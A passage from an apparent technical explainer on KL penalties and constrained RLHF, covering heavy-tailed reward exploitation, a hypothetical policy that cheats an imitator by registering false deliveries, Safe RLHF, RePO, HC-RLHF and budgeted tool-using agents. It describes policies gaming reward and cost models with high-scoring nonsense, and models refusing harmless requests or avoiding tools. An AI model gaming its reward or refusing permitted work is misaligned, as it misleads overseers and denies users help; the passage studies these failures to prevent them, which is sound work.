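When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same increase in proxy reward with less and less KL divergence. It behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so its true value hardly changes, but very occasionally it produces an output with an extremely high score. The χ² divergence of such a policy rises steeply. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, bounding the χ² divergence limits the gain in proxy reward whenever that reward has finite variance under the reference policy, but not when the tail is even heavier.

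For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite. If the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without bound. This is hard to reconcile with the measured rise and fall of the gold score. The independence assumption is probably the reason, and Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt that it holds in practice.

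They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found text so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from the reference policy, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03. So the failure wasn't a risk for those two models, both small by current standards. Tasks where the reward is money or clicks may have heavier tails. A designer can also rule out the failure by capping the reward, which is much easier than measuring its tail.

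### An imitation of a trusted policy

For language models, the reference is a learned imitation of human writing, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the imitation is. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), an optimiser can exploit unlikely possibilities that a careful Bayesian imitator isn't confident enough to rule out.

Suppose the depot installs a new terminal that the experienced driver has never used. An imitator of the driver has to allow for many ways of using it, and assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the driver will register false deliveries on it every time. A policy that does this has a divergence of at most log 1,000 = 6.9 from the imitator over the whole run, however long the run lasts, because after the first few false deliveries the imitator assigns a high probability to more of them. Over 1,000 deliveries, the divergence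 averages under 0.007 per delivery, well within a limit of 0.05. The policy's divergence from the real driver is infinite, because the driver would never register false deliveries.

Limiting a run's total divergence helps, but less than one might hope. With a limit of 0.5, the policy could still cheat throughout one run in eight. The argument applies only if the optimiser is good enough to find such openings and the imitator updates on the policy's own actions as if they were the driver's; language models do condition on their own earlier text.

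The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any still-plausible model of the driver. The paper sums up the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". In one plausible model, the driver never registers a false delivery, so the imitator gives that action probability zero. These minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. With suitable settings, staying close to this imitator restricts the system at least as much as staying close to the real driver would. But sometimes no policy is close to such a cautious imitator, and the system may never stop needing human help.

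### Moving or removing the reference

Developers who train language models to reason often reward them for a correct final answer, which a program can check. The main argument for the KL term is weaker in this setting because there is no learned reward model to exploit, and practice varies. DAPO, published by ByteDance and Tsinghua University in 2025, drops the term because learning to reason at length moves the model far from its starting point anyway. ProRL, published by Nvidia the same year, keeps the term for stability but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, because the penalty would otherwise come to dominate the updates.

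A check of the final answer doesn't cover the rest of the model's behaviour, for which the original model may still be the best available guide. Resetting the reference gradually gives up the protection of staying close to that model. With a divergence limit of 0.05, the van can go from 10% fast trips to 21% and stay within its crash limit. After one reset it can go to 34%, which exceeds the crash limit.

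## Constraints in training language models

A KL penalty keeps a language model near its reference policy, but it doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. A developer can limit harm directly by adding a cost function that measures harm and a limit on its expected value, which makes training a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The transition rule adds the chosen token to the text. An answer ends with a special end token or at a maximum length. A learned model or a fixed rule assigns a reward R(x, y) and a cost C(x, y) only after the answer ends, where x is the prompt and y is the answer. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens, too many to list in a linear program.

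### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers, and this model becomes the reference policy. People then compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns scores for which the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A score difference of 2, for example, means that 88% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, an algorithm such as PPO trains the model to maximise its score minus a KL penalty.

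A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, review how large developers have handled this conflict. OpenAI's early instruction-following models learned the trade-off from people's overall preferences. Anthropic trained one reward model on separate helpfulness and safety data, while DeepMind and later OpenAI combined the outputs of several models. The review lists Meta's Llama 2 among methods that use a safety model as a constraint, but Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, say that Llama 2's developers had to adjust the weights by hand. The publications describing these methods date from 2022 to 2024, so they don't cover how the companies train their current models.

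### Safe RLHF

The methods that use an explicit limit and a learned multiplier come mainly from academic experiments. Dai and colleagues at Peking University describe theirs as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

Seventy hired annotators first marked each answer as safe or harmful. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotators then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

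The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, by minimising

−log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂C(y₂) ),

where y₁ is the more harmful answer and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so it would stay the same if every cost rose by 10. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. Without a meaningful zero, a numerical limit would mean nothing.

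Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues consider this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d.

They set d to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The multiplier changes according to

log λ ← log λ + αλ( average cost − d ),

which keeps it positive. With α = 0.01 and λ = 1, an average cost of 5 above the limit raises λ by about 5% per update.

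The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. In each round, they generated three to six answers per prompt, had them labelled, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming).

After three rounds, the share of answers that annotators marked as harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the final model's answers with those of other versions, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The final model rated 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons, respectively.

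The study also compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high penalties improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate penalties of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF. This comparison is better evidence for the multiplier than the fall in harmful answers, because the three rounds that produced the fall also added new data and prompts. The researchers didn't run three rounds with a fixed penalty, so nobody knows how much of the fall a fixed penalty would have achieved.

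### When the cost model is wrong

The constraint applies to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself. Suppose the cost model classifies 86% of a language model's harmful answers as harmful. Training makes those answers rare, but the constraint does not penalise the other 14%. If they also score well on helpfulness, training makes them more common.

Dai and colleagues' first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or harmful. The second and third were only about 85% accurate, perhaps because the answers had become harder to judge. People labelled the answers used to calculate the final figure of 2.45%, so that measurement doesn't rely on the cost model. The figure still depends on the test prompts, and a determined user could look for others.

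Repeating the rounds is a partial remedy, because each new cost model learns from the latest language model's answers. Another is to train several models and use the most pessimistic prediction. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) reports that conservative use of such an ensemble always reduced over-optimisation with PPO, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. The experiments used reward models, but the same idea applies to cost models if training uses the highest cost that the ensemble predicts. An ensemble offers little protection against errors that all its models share, such as missing a kind of harm that the annotators never recognised.

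The opposite failure is needless refusal. A model can keep its cost low by refusing anything that looks slightly dangerous, including a question about the safe dose of a painkiller. In the fixed-penalty experiments, penalties of 5, 10 and 100 made the model more harmless but less helpful. An adjustable multiplier reduces this problem because it falls when the average cost is below the limit, but it can't correct a limit that is too strict. Labelling rules can also discourage needless refusal. Under the annotation guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, a bare refusal gets a helpfulness score of zero, so the reward favours an explanation or a safe alternative. None of these results directly measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

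### Limits on the rewards themselves

A reward can also be a weighted sum of simpler scores, such as scores for accuracy, style and relevance. The weights are hard to choose, and the model can over-optimise any of the scores. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore constrains the component scores and uses Lagrange multipliers as the weights.

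*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers first trained without a KL penalty and plotted the proxy score against the score of a gold model. The proxy score at which the gold score peaked became the target, called the proxy point. They then looked for the policy closest to the reference that reaches this target:

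min KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E_π[R] ≥ target.

Reward now appears only in the constraint, so there is no incentive to exceed the target. If the van's reference policy is the 10% driver and the target is a return of 7, the solution is p = 0.25. A higher p would increase the return but move the policy further from the reference.

When there are several scores, setting a minimum for each may not be enough. If longer answers raise both the accuracy score and the style score, the style score can pass its proxy point before the accuracy score reaches its target, so the designer also needs an upper limit on the style score. Finding the proxy points takes extra training runs and a trusted judge. Moskovitz and colleagues reduce the number of runs with a search that identifies the points during training, but the search still needs a way to evaluate the results.

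### Finding the multiplier before training

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computing time this takes. Safe RLHF also adjusts the multiplier during training, which changes the objective while the language model is still learning. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this by calculating the multiplier first and then training the language model once.

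The KL penalty makes this possible. For any multiplier, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward and safety, so the dual function has an explicit formula:

D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_ref[ exp( (R(x, y) + λh(x, y)) / β ) ] ].

Here h is the answer's safety score minus both the reference model's average safety score and the required improvement b. The inner average covers only answers from the reference model, so a developer can collect and score those answers once, then find the λ that minimises D without training anything.

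In the van example, h is 0.05 minus the route's crash probability. With the 10% driver as the reference policy and β = 2, D is 6.99 at λ = 0, 6.82 at λ = 9 and 7.00 at λ = 20. D is smallest at about λ = 9, which is the deduction per crash that made p = 0.25 the only optimal policy under this KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts, calculated multipliers for eight values of b, and trained the model with each multiplier. The measured gains in safety were close to the predicted ones and nearly met the requirements. Larger multipliers made the model safer but less helpful. The predictions and measurements both came from the same cost model, by Dai and colleagues, so their close match is weak evidence about actual harm. Huang and colleagues prove that the violation grows at most in proportion to the error in the safety model, but they measure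 that error on the reference model's answers. An answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 attempts is missing from 88% of samples of 128, even if reweighting would make it common.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model generates text, without changing the model's weights. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers conversations of any length, whereas Dai and colleagues trained only on single answers. It treats a conversation as a discounted CMDP with no fixed end and proves that its two algorithms converge to the best feasible policy.

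### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). The invented costs below illustrate this for two policies that each answer four prompts.

| Prompt | Cost under policy A | Cost under policy B |
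|---|---|---|
| Pasta recipe | −12 | −3 |
| Tax form | −9 | −2 |
| Painkiller dose | −7 | −1 |
| Making a weapon | 8 | −2 |
| Average cost | −5 | −2 |
| Average of the costs above zero, counting the rest as zero | 2 | 0 |

Policy A is feasible with a limit of −3 and policy B is not, even though only policy A gives a harmful answer. Lowering the cost of its pasta recipe from −12 to −16 would help nobody, but it would let policy A meet even a limit of −6.

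Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces the cost with max(C, 0), so a safe answer earns no credit for being even safer. Its objective is

E[ R(x, y) − λ max(C(x, y), 0) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

No policy can bring the average of max(C, 0) below zero, so Slater's condition fails. RePO therefore treats λ as a penalty that rises whenever harmful answers appear and never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that a penalty with no upper limit is equivalent to a constraint on every answer. But their algorithm caps the penalty to keep training stable, so the trained model can still give some harmful answers.

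The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains directly on preference pairs, first for one goal and then for the other. The cost model evaluated one set of answers, and GPT-4 evaluated another.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
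| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost far below zero, but the cost model still classifies 9.4% of its answers as harmful. RePO roughly halves that share without reducing helpfulness.

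The last two columns also give weak evidence that policies exploit the cost model. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF is safer than SACPO according to the cost model but less safe according to GPT-4, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had found answers that the cost model wrongly approves. The evidence is weak because the two judges scored responses to mostly different prompts, and both rated Safe RLHF safer on Llama3.2-3B. There is more direct evidence from Peng and colleagues, who had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully to stop the language model from producing meaningless text that scored well.

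*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends limiting the average cost, arguing that a limit on every answer would make training depend on the single worst one, which is brittle. RePO avoids most of this brittleness by averaging the harmful costs instead of taking the maximum. The method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies a fixed penalty whenever the average cost exceeds the limit, so it would not penalise policy A at a limit of −3.

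### A safety test before release

Training can also end with a policy whose true average cost is above the limit because the estimate came from a limited sample. Chittepu and colleagues address this with HC-RLHF, where HC stands for high-confidence. They set some prompts aside, train on the others with a slightly stricter limit, and then test the finished model on the prompts it hasn't seen. The model passes if

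average cost + t · s/√m ≤ limit,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the chosen confidence. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one.

Suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 8 and the limit is zero. At 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. The left side is then −0.04 with 4,000 test prompts, so the model passes, but 0.12 with 1,000, so the same model fails.

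If the sample average is normally distributed, HC-RLHF returns a model that breaks the limit with probability at most the chosen δ. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, it never returned an unsafe model. A method that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama3.2-3B once for each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the limits of −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

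The test still limits an average, so policy A would pass it easily with enough prompts. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when people rephrase requests to evade detection. Their cost model learns only from rankings, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a limit of zero has no clear connection to the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an improvement over the reference model, because adding a constant to every score leaves the improvement unchanged.

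### Agents with budgets and tools

An agent built on a language model can search the web, run programs and buy things, so its costs include money and time as well as harmful text. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) trains web agents under a framework that combines request budgets, accumulated delay and penalties for failure. It argues that most constrained methods suit short tasks with a single cost, whereas a web agent has several kinds of cost, which build up over many pages and calls to outside services.

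*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an agent a hard budget for each task and sets a price per call for each tool. An average budget would let the agent overspend on one task if it saved on others. The state is the whole text of the task so far, including earlier tool calls and their results, so the agent can take past spending into account, as in Sauté RL.

Penalising tool use can also produce something like needless refusal. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help. A budget on tool use, enforced by a multiplier that starts at zero, is milder because it adds no penalty until the agent exceeds the budget.

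Budgets are a poor way to prevent unauthorised actions, because a limit on their average number still permits some. *MENTOR* (2026) instead uses a shield. A designer specifies which steps must come before others, for example that a travel-booking agent must check the distance before booking a train or a flight. If the agent tries to book too early, the shield blocks the call and identifies the missing step. It can also set the probability of a forbidden tool name to zero while the language model is writing the call. It forbids a name only if every call to that tool would be unsafe, and otherwise blocks only unsafe input values.

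The rules are exact, but tools often return ordinary text, and *MENTOR* relies on a second language model to convert it into events the rules can use. If this model wrongly records that the agent has checked the distance, the shield will allow the booking.
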